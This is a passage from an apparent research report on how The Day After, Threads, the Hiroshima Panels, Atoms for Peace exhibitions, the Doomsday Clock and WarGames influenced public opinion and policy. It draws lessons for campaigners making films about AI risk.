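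The White House also prepared for the film. In a memo of 3 November headed *The Day After*, Kevin Hopkins (1983), who directed its Office of Policy Information, predicted a significant effect on public opinion and proposed that Reagan speak on television just before the broadcast. He also drafted a newspaper article advising conservatives to accept that nuclear war would be horrific, because a full-scale one would end civilisation, and to argue about how to prevent it. They should not criticise the film's quality, its politics or ABC's decision to show it.

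Hopkins then rewrote the plot so that the United States declares a freeze on its own, the Soviet Union takes this for weakness and blockades Berlin, and the same war follows. His version is a political argument rather than a forecast, but it shows a limit of the film. An hour of convincing destruction gives viewers a reason to want the war prevented, but both sides claimed to be preventing it. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) describes how the White House used this approach in a publicity plan, with talking points for officials and friendly columnists, so that viewers would come away supporting deterrence.

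### The discussion programme

Right after the film, ABC broadcast a live edition of its discussion programme *Viewpoint*. The presenter, Ted Koppel, invited viewers to look out of the window and see that their neighbourhoods were still there. He then interviewed the secretary of state, George Shultz, who agreed that nuclear war was unacceptable and said that avoiding it had been American policy for decades. When Koppel asked what citizens could do, Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. Koppel asked whether there was anything else, and Shultz did not answer the question.

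The panel included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the writer and Auschwitz survivor Elie Wiesel. Sagan said that a real war would be worse than the film. Three weeks earlier he had presented his theory of nuclear winter, in which smoke and dust from burning cities would block sunlight and freeze crops around the world. Kissinger asked whether the country was to make policy by "scaring ourselves to death". When an audience member supported the freeze, another asked whether everything in the film could still happen under a freeze. Sagan replied that it would be a good first step. Viewers who watched the whole programme therefore heard the government adopt the film's message and heard the movement's main demand questioned.

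*The Day After* did not cause the expected panic. The Christian Science Monitor's *Citizens, scientists, US officials respond to 'The Day After'* (1983) reported that more than 100 people stayed to talk at a church in Kansas City, Kansas, many of them visibly shaken, but help lines elsewhere were mostly quiet. Thousands of people rang the White House, but their calls are poor evidence of public opinion because the script's introduction and question both favoured the president. According to the Reagan Library's *Telephone Call Tally Sheets (Comments)* (1983), the script told callers that nothing was more important to him than preventing nuclear war, then asked whether he was "on the right track" in trying to reduce the number of nuclear weapons. The sheets did have a category for callers who opposed both nuclear war and the president.

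### What the studies found

Schofield and Pavelchak's survey, reported in *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), found the largest effects. They questioned members of the public at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient, and people's feelings about it and estimates of its likelihood changed. Respondents thought they had less chance of surviving a nuclear war, had less wish to survive one, and had less faith that their own political actions could help prevent one. Even so, they were more likely to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Many of the other changes also occurred in people who had not watched it, so Schofield and Pavelchak suggested that the controversy over the film had contributed to the effect.

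The political scientists Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman also questioned a panel of people before and after the film. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reports that their viewers thought more about nuclear war afterwards, and that the less educated changed most. People who had read newspaper articles about the subject or discussed it with others also thought about it more. Attitudes to arms control and defence spending did not change. A team led by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp concluded that excitement in the media had raised the issue's salience more than the film itself had.

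For *Before and after the day after* (1986), Crossen, Smith and their colleagues surveyed randomly chosen Americans nationwide by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, before and after the film. They also counted calls and letters to the White House, Congress, ABC and anti-nuclear groups. They found no transformation in views of nuclear war or defence, and no new crusade against nuclear weapons. The one surprise was a gain for Reagan, which the researchers compared to the way the public rallies to a president in a crisis. Meyer had intended the opposite, and the White House had feared it. Shultz's appearance straight after the film may have helped Reagan, though the surveys cannot separate his effect from the film's.

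Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, expected the film to weaken people's intention to oppose nuclear war, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. The same reasoning lies behind the advice that a fear appeal should include an effective response. Sixty-three undergraduates answered questions before and after watching, and 316 students who had not seen the film also completed questionnaires. Viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while non-viewers became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. Steyaert suggested that all the discussion had made non-viewers think more about nuclear war, but less gloomily than viewers did. The students chose whether to watch, so the groups may have differed from the start. Most other studies did not find this pattern.

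Daniel, Wolff and Smith (1987), in *War of the Worlds Revisited*, gave 37 volunteers standard mood questionnaires immediately before and after the film. Average anxiety rose from 41 to 55 on a scale from 20 to 80, and depression and hostility rose too. Three days later, scores had returned roughly to their starting levels among the 19 people who sent back another questionnaire. The 18 who did not reply may have been more upset or simply less interested. The volunteers were also unusual, since half of them watched in a Unitarian church and 13 were already active in groups that raised awareness of nuclear war. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a film about accidents in a woodworking shop had made students about as anxious. The strength of an audience's feelings straight after a film is evidently a poor guide to how large a danger they think they have seen.

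Fiske, a social psychologist, reviewed these studies alongside other research on attitudes to nuclear war. The most consistent effect was that both viewers and non-viewers thought about nuclear war more, though this faded after several weeks. People also came to expect less food, less medical care, fewer survivors and less chance of rebuilding the country after a nuclear war. Many rang anti-nuclear groups, mostly to ask for information. But more than a dozen studies, with samples ranging from single classrooms to the whole country, found no effect on the policies people wanted.

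An older and much smaller film had similar effects. In 1970 researchers tested *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, a documentary that uses footage from the two bombed cities. It made viewers more anxious and less eager to survive a nuclear war, but did not change their policy preferences. So the result for *The Day After* probably did not depend on its invented characters or its publicity.

### Why the studies disagree

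Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers asked different questions. Schofield and Pavelchak asked how often people thought about nuclear war, how it made them feel and what they meant to do. Pollsters asked about government policy and found little change. Both results can be right, because a person can worry about nuclear war for a week and still believe that a strong arsenal prevents it.

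Timing explains some of the remaining difference between the studies' results. By the evening of the broadcast, Americans had seen weeks of articles, warnings and arguments about the film. Crossen and colleagues ran their first survey that evening, so their starting figures already included any effect of this publicity. Schofield and Pavelchak started two weeks earlier and could measure more of that effect, but their later interviews were more exposed to other events. Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on medium-range missiles three days after the broadcast, which could have made people gloomier about nuclear war whether or not they had watched the film.

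The publicity also spoiled the comparison between viewers and non-viewers. Non-viewers are normally used to estimate what would have happened without the film, but these had read about it, heard colleagues discuss it and perhaps avoided it because they expected it to upset them. A small difference between the groups might mean that the film had no effect, or that the film and the controversy around it affected both groups. One experiment also suggested that viewers found the film more upsetting because they had heard that it would be, although Schofield and Pavelchak's early results suggested the opposite.

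Opinion also had little room to move, because about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, with little difference by age, sex, income or education. David Craig, a television producer who has written a book about the film, told GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, that it caused only a "nominal shift" because the public already favoured disarmament. This does not explain the whole result, as the film also failed to change opinion on defence spending, where people were less united.

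Low viewership cannot explain the flat polls either, because more than half of American adults saw *The Day After*. If the film had made those viewers ten percentage points more favourable to some policy, national support would have risen by about five points, enough for a pair of ordinary polls to detect.

Fiske concluded from the studies available in 1986 that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought nuclear war was, or on whether they thought they could influence policy, but Schofield and Pavelchak reported effects on both. Powell's later collection of polls does not resolve this contradiction. Across differently worded questions, the average share of Americans who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable was 40% in 1982 and 39% in 1983, and fell to about 23% by 1991. The 1983 figure mixes polls from before and after the film, so at most, these polls show that the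 film started no lasting rise in the expectation of war.

Fiske's theory that people tend to feel more strongly whatever they already felt when an issue becomes more salient fits most of the findings. Overpeck describes two families interviewed by a television news programme after the film. The Bartons, who supported a freeze, thought it would wake people up. The Levys, who supported deterrence, thought it was propaganda to make Americans disarm. Neither family changed its mind or could point to a particular scene that supported its view.

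A mini-series with the opposite politics did no better at persuading people. ABC's *Amerika* (1987) showed the United States under Soviet occupation, with Soviet troops travelling under the United Nations flag. EPPC (1987), a Washington think tank, reported a survey by William Adams, who had also worked on the telephone surveys for *The Day After*. Before the series, 49% of his sample thought the United Nations was doing a good job, and afterwards 50% did.

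### The War Game and Threads

*The War Game* and *Threads*, Britain's two best-known films about nuclear war, have large reputations but left much less evidence of their effects, which have hardly been measured. Overpeck complains that scholars of nuclear films have usually analysed what is on the screen and assumed that audiences understood it the same way. This is certainly true of work on these two films.

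Peter Watkins made *The War Game* for the BBC in 1965. It presents a nuclear attack on Kent as a news documentary, with a calm narrator, shaky camerawork and interviews in which ordinary people reveal how little they know about radiation. Police shoot people too badly burned to treat, and later execute looters. The BBC decided not to broadcast the film, calling it "too horrifying for the medium of broadcasting". Before the decision, the BBC's chairman, Lord Normanbrook, had arranged for senior officials to see it and told the government that a broadcast might significantly affect public attitudes to the nuclear deterrent. Historians still dispute how far the government influenced the decision.

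The film went to cinemas and public meetings instead, and won an Academy Award as a documentary. The BBC did not broadcast it until 1985, in the week before the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. For twenty years it mostly reached people who sought it out, including supporters of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, who showed it in local halls. Meyer had wanted to avoid that kind of audience for *The Day After*. The ban gave the film notoriety that a single broadcast might not have, but nobody can say whether a broadcast would have changed opinion in 1965. Normanbrook predicted almost the same effect as Hopkins did for *The Day After*, and the American studies found no such change in policy views.

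BBC Two broadcast *Threads*, written by Barry Hines and directed by Mick Jackson, in September 1984. It follows two Sheffield families through a nuclear attack and continues for more than a decade afterwards, by which time the survivors farm by hand under a damaged sky and their children barely speak. The city's emergency committee, which is supposed to organise relief, dies in its bunker under the town hall. About seven million people watched, a large audience for BBC Two but a much smaller share of the country than *The Day After* reached.

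Many viewers have since described how badly *Threads* frightened them. Their recollections show that some people remembered the film for decades, a lasting effect that the American studies could not have detected because they all ended within months. But the recollections come from the people it affected most, who are the most likely to write about it, and they are mostly memories of fear. They do not show whether those viewers came to want different defence policies, or whether the film persuaded anybody that the government's advice on surviving an attack was useless, as it was plainly meant to. A before-and-after survey in 1984 could easily have tested the second point, because the film contradicts specific official advice.

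### What carries over to films about AI

The most useful finding for people who make films about AI is that heightened attention is brief. The attention that followed *The Day After* lasted a few weeks, during which people looked for information more than they joined protests. The groups that benefited had telephone numbers, meetings and leaflets ready beforehand. A filmmaker who considers what viewers should do only after releasing an AI film would probably miss most of this period.

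The gain for Reagan is also a warning. His officials did not dispute the film's horror and said that their policy was the way to prevent it. A government that wants to build powerful AI quickly could use a film about an AI disaster in the same way, arguing that the country must get there before a less careful rival. Filmmakers could make this harder by showing not only the disaster but also why a race itself increases the danger. *The Day After* kept the causes of its war in background news bulletins, which left Hopkins free to supply his own.

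The comparison with AI films is weaker in other ways. By 1983, nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities, and cameras had recorded the results. AI systems have already harmed people, but none has caused a disaster on the scale that films about superintelligence show. A sceptic could say that *The Day After* exaggerated the risk of war, but could not dismiss its weapons as science fiction. Makers of AI films have to overcome that dismissal before they can frighten anyone, and the ridicule objection suggests that some viewers will never take the threat seriously.

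Both sides in 1983 also broadly agreed about what a nuclear war would do. Some officials had talked as though most people could survive, and later climate models suggested that Sagan's nuclear winter was too severe. But Hopkins, Shultz and the freeze campaigners all accepted that a full exchange would be a catastrophe, so they argued about policy. AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are possible at all. A film about AI risk that showed only the consequences would not answer people who doubt the steps leading to them. It would need to make those steps believable, whereas *The Day After* could largely rely on its audience's knowledge of the Cold War.

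But this disagreement may give AI films more influence over beliefs. By 1983 Americans had lived with nuclear weapons for 38 years, and Fiske found that their views had changed remarkably little over that period. Views of AI are newer and, at least until recently, less settled, so an AI film might change policy views even though *The Day After* did not.

The freeze movement also had a demand short enough to fit on a badge and members who could spread it. AI risk campaigners differ in what they ask for, including a pause, a ban on superintelligence, independent testing and liability for developers. Most Americans already favour slowing AI development and imposing safety standards, much as there was broad support for a freeze in 1983. An AI film that followed the same pattern would add few supporters, but it might make existing ones care more for a few weeks. That would be most useful if campaigners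 had already agreed on what to ask for.

Finally, it would be hard for an AI film to reach so many people at once. Craig observes that television events of this kind are difficult to create now that audiences are spread across streaming services. Controversy also helped *The Day After*. According to Overpeck, it brought in tens of millions more viewers than anyone had expected, and the White House, Falwell and the *National Review* generated much of it. An AI film would lack that publicity unless prominent people attacked it.

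## Art and exhibitions of the nuclear age

Paintings and exhibitions about nuclear weapons reached people more slowly than *The Day After*, which a national television audience watched in one evening. They reached one town or museum at a time, but some stayed on show for decades. Nobody studied their audiences as closely as psychologists studied the film's. The evidence is mostly attendance figures, a few surveys, and the papers of officials who funded these works or worried about them.

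### The Hiroshima Panels

Iri Maruki, an ink painter from Hiroshima, took the first train from Tokyo to the city when he heard that a new weapon had hit it. According to the Los Angeles Times (2020), he arrived on 9 August 1945, and his wife Toshi, an oil painter, followed a few days later. They spent a month carrying the injured, cremating the dead and looking for food.

After the war, the painters Toshi and Iri Maruki meant to paint happy, peaceful faces, but the models who came to their studio had scars or had lost relatives. In 1948, fearing another war, the couple decided to paint what the bomb had done. They showed the first three panels, *Ghosts*, *Fire* and *Water*, in Tokyo from February 1950 and in Hiroshima that October. Each is 7.2 metres long and full of life-size people with burned and swollen bodies. Toshi said that others pictured the bomb as clouds and scorched ruins, but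 she "truly wanted to paint only people" (Shimotaka, 2025, *Documenting Hiroshima 80 years after A-bombing*). By 1982 the couple had painted 15 panels.

The first panels mattered partly because of when they appeared. The American occupation authorities strictly censored photographs of the atomic bombings until 1952, according to *The Family of Man in Japan* (Takenaka, 2020), so many people who saw the panels before then had probably never seen a picture of the victims. A group of Hiroshima poets helped to organise the exhibition there, and by 1953 the panels had gone to about 170 places in Japan. In May 1951 the Hiroshima prefectural government asked local authorities to report on who was attending, because the people involved seemed to be "stirring up anti-American and anti-war sentiments". The request shows that officials expected the paintings to influence people, as the BBC's chairman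 did with *The War Game*, but not that the paintings actually did so.

LinguaHiroshima's *Global tour of the Marukis' visual account of A-bomb tragedies* (2020) lists exhibitions of the panels between 1954 and 1964 in Europe, including communist countries, and in China, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The panels reached American cities in 1970 and 1971. As the work grew, more people told the painters their stories, which the Embassy of Japan in the UK says went into later panels. Visitors' reactions survive mainly as anecdotes. A catalogue from the Queensland Art Gallery (1958) retells Toshi's conversation with a young man who thought the couple should have painted a baby burned and blackened, as it really was. She agreed but said their feelings had stopped them.

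The largest protest of the period came after an American hydrogen bomb test in March 1954, when fallout hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon No. 5. Housewives in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, began a petition against hydrogen bombs. Within about a year, 32 million people, a third of the population, had signed petitions of this kind, according to Tanaka and Kuznick (2011), in *Japan, the Atomic Bomb, and the "Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Power"*. The fallout and the contaminated tuna that reached the shops explain the timing of the protest much better than the panels do, since the panels had already been touring for four years. The clearest link between the panels and the protest is that the Marukis made the Suginami campaign the subject of their tenth panel in 1956, as Tanaka (2019) describes in *Hiroshima Panels X "Petition" on display in Suginami, Tokyo*.

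Yukinori Okamura, a curator at the gallery that owns most of the panels, told The Japan Times (2025) that they let people imagine the bombing "as a future that could happen to them". Visitors can do this because they know the bombing happened and the painters were there. No AI takeover has happened, so an artist depicting one has no witnesses or relics to draw on. Artists who deal with the present harms of AI do have such sources. For instance, a man whom the police arrested after a mistaken facial recognition match can describe his night in a cell.

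### The hydrogen bomb in The Family of Man

In 1955 Edward Steichen, the head of photography at the Museum of Modern Art (MoMA) in New York, exhibited 503 photographs of people around the world to show that humanity is one family. More than a quarter of a million people saw the exhibition there, according to Turner's *The Family of Man and the Politics of Attention*. The United States Information Agency, the government's publicity service abroad, then sponsored an eight-year world tour. MoMA's *The Family of Man* puts the total audience at more than nine million.

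One of the last rooms of the New York exhibition held a glowing picture, six feet by eight, of the fireball from an American hydrogen bomb test. The US government had supplied it, and it was the only colour photograph on show, according to a caption by Steichen's assistant Miller (1955). Nearby was a warning by the philosopher Bertrand Russell that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Steichen wanted visitors to connect the explosion with nine photographs of troubled faces, as though those people were thinking about it. One of the nine, taken by Yosuke Yamahata in Nagasaki the day after the bombing, showed an injured boy holding a rice ball.

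In *The Nuclear Family of Man*, the art historian O'Brian (2008) thinks that the warning failed because the rest of the exhibition was so cheerful. A reviewer at the time complained that the explosion looked like "any other splash of orange fire". O'Brian adds that there is no direct way to find out how visitors responded, which may be too pessimistic, since surveys of visitors in Munich and Mexico City survive. His argument about proportion is still a good one, because the exhibition had only a few pictures of danger among hundreds of weddings, harvests and children.

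In Japan the local organisers replaced the explosion with Yamahata's photographs of Nagasaki. Four pictures of survivors hung against a wall-sized view of ruins and burned corpses. The exhibition opened in a Tokyo department store on 21 March 1956. When the Emperor visited two days later, the organisers hid the wall behind a white curtain, although the head of his household said he had intended the Emperor to see the photographs. Soon afterwards the organisers took the pictures down, keeping only the one of the boy with the rice ball.

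Steichen explained that the exhibition dealt with themes common to all people and avoided specific events. Yamahata asked whether the atomic bombing could be called simply a specific event. Steichen had already removed a photograph of a lynching in Mississippi from the New York exhibition because he thought it might become the focus of attention. Both times, he put the exhibition's theme of harmony ahead of testimony from a real atrocity.

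But the removal also publicized the photographs. Newspapers reported on the curtain, nine leading photographers, editors and critics signed a protest, and the magazine *Asahi Graph* printed a picture of the whole wall and asked the Emperor, in the headline, to look at it. Takenaka links the anger to memories of wartime and occupation censorship. More than a million people saw the exhibition in Japan, but almost all of them saw it without the other Nagasaki photographs.

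### Atoms for Peace

While *The Family of Man* was travelling around Japan, the same agency was touring a bigger exhibition to make people less afraid of nuclear technology. The tour followed from President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations in December 1953, in which he promised to share the peaceful uses of atomic energy. A progress report in the Eisenhower Library lists exhibitions in Brazil, Germany and Italy in 1954, and Bruno says in *L'exposition sur les usages pacifiques de l'énergie atomique (1955-1957)* that about 30 countries received one.

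The motives were partly military. Tanaka and Kuznick quote the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, at which Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the taboo on using atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. A Defense Department consultant had argued that people would accept the bomb more readily if atomic energy were also used constructively. Japan became an urgent case after the Lucky Dragon incident.

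The Tokyo exhibition opened on 1 November 1955. Its co-sponsor was the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun*, whose owner, Matsutaro Shoriki, joined the cabinet that month and took charge of atomic energy. Visitors saw a full-size model of a reactor and a pair of "magic hands", mechanical arms for handling radioactive material. The organisers questioned visitors before and after they went round, and the United States Information Agency (1955) received the results by telegram:

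| Visitors who | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| expected to benefit personally from atomic energy | 76% | 87% |
| wanted Japan to go ahead with atomic research on a broad scale | 76% | 85% |
| thought the US had made the most progress in peaceful uses | 57% | 71% |
| thought the Soviet Union had | 19% | 9% |
| thought the US sincerely wanted to share its knowledge | 41% | 53% |

These are the most useful figures for any exhibition of the period, but the agency was evaluating its own work, as a modern campaign group does when it tests its own videos. Its staff ran the survey, picked out four key questions and reported a success to headquarters. They had no control group and did not question anybody later. The telegram does not include the number of respondents or whether the same people answered twice. Three-quarters of the visitors already favoured atomic research when they arrived, and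 45% were students. The largest gains were in opinions of the United States, not of atomic energy.

A survey in Osaka the following April covered 500 visitors, according to the Social Science Japan Data Archive's *Survey on the Use of Atomic Energy for Peaceful Purposes, 1956* (1998). Half answered questions about their opinions of atomic energy and half about which exhibits had impressed them, so the survey cannot show whether visitors who were impressed by the reactor model also had a favourable opinion of atomic energy.

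National opinion took longer to change. An agency survey in April 1956, after the exhibition had visited several large cities, found that 60% of Japanese thought nuclear energy would be "more of a curse than a boon". But Tanaka and Kuznick also report that the share who associated the word "atom" with "harmful" fell from 70% in 1956 to 30% in 1958. The exhibition cannot have caused this drop alone, because about 2.5 million people saw it on its tour, under 3% of the population. Even if it had converted all of them, the national figure would have fallen by less than three points. Newspapers, films and lectures reached many more people, and the newspapers often sponsored the exhibition. The exhibition did not cause the policy either, since the Japanese parliament had first voted money for nuclear research in March 1954, 20 months before the Tokyo opening.

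The most contentious stop was Hiroshima, where the exhibition opened in May 1956 in the Peace Memorial Museum, then less than a year old. To make room, the city moved out more than 2,000 objects that recorded the bombing. The city said no other building was big enough, but the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Evolution of the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum, Part 2* (2019) cites a newspaper report from the time, which said the Americans had asked for the move because the relics might undermine the exhibition's purpose. Zwigenberg (2012), in *The Coming of a Second Sun*, quotes a survivor's complaint that the energy which had destroyed the city was now removing "our most sacred relics". Others said the city should spend its exhibition money on survivors' welfare.

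About 109,500 people visited the exhibition in 22 days. Some survivors left reassured, including a group of young women whom Americans had taken to the United States for plastic surgery. They wrote that they had been anxious beforehand but now understood that atomic power could help humanity. The philosopher Ichiro Moritaki, a leading survivor, wanted to know why the exhibition did not explain what would happen to the waste or what to do if a reactor failed. Yet that August, at the first meeting of the national survivors' organisation, he called for atomic power to serve human happiness, a statement he later regretted.

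Zwigenberg sees good evidence of a change of opinion, because a proposal to build a reactor in Hiroshima had met fierce opposition only a year earlier. The comparison is suggestive, but people may object to a reactor in their own city, which could become a military target, without objecting to nuclear power in general. Zwigenberg acknowledges that the survivors' organisation also wanted compensation and had to avoid offending conservative politicians. Some prominent survivors had supported peaceful atomic energy since the 1940s.

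The city kept some of the American exhibits after the tour. In a January 1958 dispatch, American officials in Tokyo said the layout had an advantage because visitors would see the relics first and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy last, "thus tempering" what they had seen. These exhibits were gone by 1967. The museum drew some 53 million visitors in its first 50 years, but surveys measuring how its ordinary displays affected their opinions are hard to find.

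### The Enola Gay dispute

The National Air and Space Museum in Washington, part of the Smithsonian Institution, ran into trouble over its plan to exhibit relics of the bombing of Hiroshima for the fiftieth anniversary in 1995. Curators planned the exhibition around the front section of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. They also intended to present historians' arguments about whether the bomb had been necessary, and to borrow objects from Japan, including a child's lunch box with its burned contents.

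In 1994 the Air Force Association, a group that supports the US Air Force, attacked the exhibition's draft script for dwelling on Japanese suffering and saying too little about Japanese aggression. The American Legion, a large veterans' organisation, joined in. Opponents often quoted an early draft in which the curators wrote that, for most Americans, the conflict was "a war of vengeance". The Senate passed a resolution calling the script revisionist and offensive to veterans. The curators rewrote it several times, which lost them the support of many historians without satisfying the veterans. In January 1995, after dozens of members of Congress had demanded the director's dismissal, the Smithsonian, which depended on Congress for most of its money, cancelled the exhibition.

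A simpler display of the aircraft, with the crew's recollections, opened that June and drew nearly four million people in three years. In a 2025 thesis summarised in Air University's *Public Opinion and Nuclear Deterrence*, Yann Bonnet argues that the replacement presented the bomb purely as a justified measure that saved lives. He attributes this to Americans' devotion to a heroic account of the wartime generation.

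Both sides had witnesses. Veterans who had expected to invade Japan believed the bomb had saved their lives, and they objected to an exhibition whose most moving objects had belonged to the Japanese dead. Their opponents feared that without those objects visitors would see only a machine. Each group assumed the display would shape what millions of people thought about the bombing, but nobody had tested the draft on visitors. A museum of AI that relied on money from a government or a technology company could face similar pressure, with fewer witnesses to call on.

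### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock, the best-known image of nuclear danger, began as a magazine cover. In 1947 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, founded by scientists who had worked on the bomb, asked the landscape painter Martyl Langsdorf for a cover. Langsdorf, whose husband was one of those scientists, drew the last quarter of a clock face to convey urgency. She set the hands at seven minutes to midnight because it looked right to her.

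The clock became an institution when the journal's editor, Eugene Rabinowitch, started moving its hands, setting them to three minutes to midnight in 1949 after the first Soviet atomic test. A board of experts now decides the setting, which has ranged from 17 minutes to midnight in 1991, at the end of the Cold War, to 100 seconds or less since 2020. The board now also considers climate change, biological threats and AI. Each announcement gives journalists a number, a comparison with the previous setting and a picture that readers already know. Attention to nuclear war faded within weeks of *The Day After*, but the *Bulletin* can revive some of it every January with little effort.

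However, the image conveys little more than that a group of experts is worried, and it offers no threat model. The setting is a matter of judgement. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, the hands stayed at seven minutes to midnight. The next year they moved back to 12 minutes to midnight after a treaty limiting nuclear tests. The *Bulletin* argues that the clock reflects lasting trends and that the crisis was over too quickly to affect it. The psychologist Steven Pinker has dismissed the clock as a propaganda stunt. Press coverage shows only that the announcements reach people.

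In 2024 IMD, a Swiss business school, introduced an AI Safety Clock modelled on the Doomsday Clock and set it at 29 minutes to midnight. It has the same limitation, and its readers also have to be told what midnight stands for, whereas readers in 1947 already knew from photographs of Hiroshima's ruins.

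## Presidents, officials and the works said to have moved them

A film can also influence policy by influencing a president who watches it. The best-known stories of this kind concern Ronald Reagan, who watched two films about nuclear war in 1983, and Joe Biden, who watched a film about a rogue AI in 2023. The viewing and the policy are usually easy to document, but the connection between them usually has to be inferred, and the inference depends on what officials would have done anyway.

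Presidents see so many films that one could precede a policy change by coincidence. Reagan watched one or two on many weekends at Camp David, his country retreat, according to a list published by the Reagan Library. On 3 June 1983, the night before he saw *WarGames*, he watched *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who have criminals killed, and nobody credits it with any change to the courts.

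### Reagan's question about WarGames

In *WarGames*, the Pentagon puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles because too many officers refused to launch them in a drill. A teenager looking for new video games accidentally dials into the computer and starts a game of nuclear war, which the computer cannot tell from the real thing. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, arranged the Camp David screening. The Reagans had been regular guests at his parents' house, and he says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that he called Nancy Reagan's office.

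Four days later, Reagan met his defence advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss arms talks with the Soviet Union. Fred Kaplan's *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack* (2016) describes how the president recounted the film's plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" Vessey came back a week later and told him the problem was "much worse than you think". On 17 September 1984, fifteen months after he asked the question, Reagan signed the White House directive NSDD-145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984). It ordered federal agencies to protect computers and communications that carried classified or sensitive information. It also gave the leading role to the secretary of defense and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which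 intercepts foreign communications.

There is good evidence that Reagan asked the question. The Reagan Library's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) confirm the meeting and the number of members of Congress, and list Vessey as a participant. Staff prepared most of these papers beforehand, so the papers cannot confirm what Reagan said, but Kaplan also interviewed participants. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched the film with the Reagans, also says that the president brought it up with members of Congress.

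### What the government was already doing

Experts had been giving the same warning for 16 years. In *Dark Territory*, Kaplan describes a 1967 paper by Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, which was a think tank that advised the Air Force. Ware warned that once many people could reach a computer over a network, a skilled intruder could get from its unprotected parts to its secrets. The managers of the first such network, the forerunner of the internet, thought security would slow them down. In 1980 Lasker and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, asked Ware whether an outsider could dial into a military computer. He told them officers left a line open so they could work from home at weekends.

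Ware's warning reached the president through the film. Vessey passed the question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA, and Latham answered it. He was a friend of Ware's and had already heard the warning. He knew that the NSA was breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, and assumed that other countries could do the same to the United States.

Other parts of the government were also working on the problem. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had reported in April 1982 that the agencies' information systems were highly vulnerable to fraud and abuse. A later CIA document refers to a directive on the security of intelligence computers dated 4 January 1983. Officials were apparently already rewriting that directive by the time of the film. At a meeting held before 21 June, members reviewed the agreements behind the latest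 of several drafts, according to the minutes in the CIA's *Director of Central Intelligence Security Committee Computer Security Subcommittee* (1983).

NSDD-145 began as a revision of a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The CIA's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983) is an early draft with a covering note. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council staff convened a small group, which first met on 29 August 1983 and worked from an NSA draft. The group's draft extended the old policy to computers, which the CIA official who wrote the note called a significant and controversial change. The timing fits Kaplan's account, since the group first met about ten weeks after Vessey's reply. But neither the draft nor the note mentions Vessey, the president's question or the film.

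Papers released by the CIA (1983) show that its deputy director had computers taken out of the directive that winter, leaving a draft about communications alone. In February 1984 the NSA produced a new draft that contained everything the CIA had opposed. The CIA would probably have found computers harder to remove if the president had been pressing for action on them. In his testimony, *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive (NSDD) 145*, Warren Reed (1985) said that officials who worked on the directive had told the auditors that getting it issued was an "uphill struggle". Reed did not mention the film either, though an auditor had little reason to.

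Some writers also credit *WarGames* with the first federal law against hacking, which Congress passed in 1984. This claim appears in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018) and in the oral history, but both times it comes from the technology lawyer Kevin Bankston, who points out that members of Congress watched clips from the film at their hearings. Congress also had a real case to consider. In the summer of 1983, the FBI caught a group of Milwaukee teenagers who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and one of the teenagers testified to Congress that September. The film gave legislators an easy way to explain the problem, but they would probably have acted on hacking within a few years anyway.

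The same is probably true of NSDD-145. Without the film, officials would still have faced an outdated directive, an ambitious NSA and two decades of warnings. Reagan's question may have brought computers into the revision sooner, and Kaplan is right that it took Ware's concern to a level of government it had not reached before. A memo connecting Vessey's reply to the August working group would strengthen the case for the film's influence.

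NSDD-145 also did not address the film's main warning, which was about letting a machine decide when to launch. It dealt with the part of the plot that the NSA knew how to handle and wanted responsibility for. General James Hartinger, who commanded the real headquarters shown in the film, had told the writers that he liked the warning because the Pentagon kept trying to take people out of the process. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, says that the government put more people back in control after Reagan saw the film, but he cites no order or document.

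Congress objected to how much responsibility the NSA had been given. A 1987 law, described in EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*, put a civilian agency in charge of unclassified government computers and limited the NSA to technical help. The policy attributed to the film therefore lasted about three years in its original form.

Bankston makes an even larger claim about Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1983 plan to shoot down missiles with weapons such as lasers in space. He traces it to science fiction, because the novelists Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle ran a council of writers and aerospace experts whose reports supplied some of the language of Reagan's speech. But the novelists influenced Reagan as advisers with a written proposal rather than through their fiction. They also had allies in Congress. On the morning of the *WarGames* question, Reagan had a meeting with Senator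 Malcolm Wallop, who had told him in a letter that April that he had been urging the government for four years to build space lasers.

### Reagan's diary and The Day After

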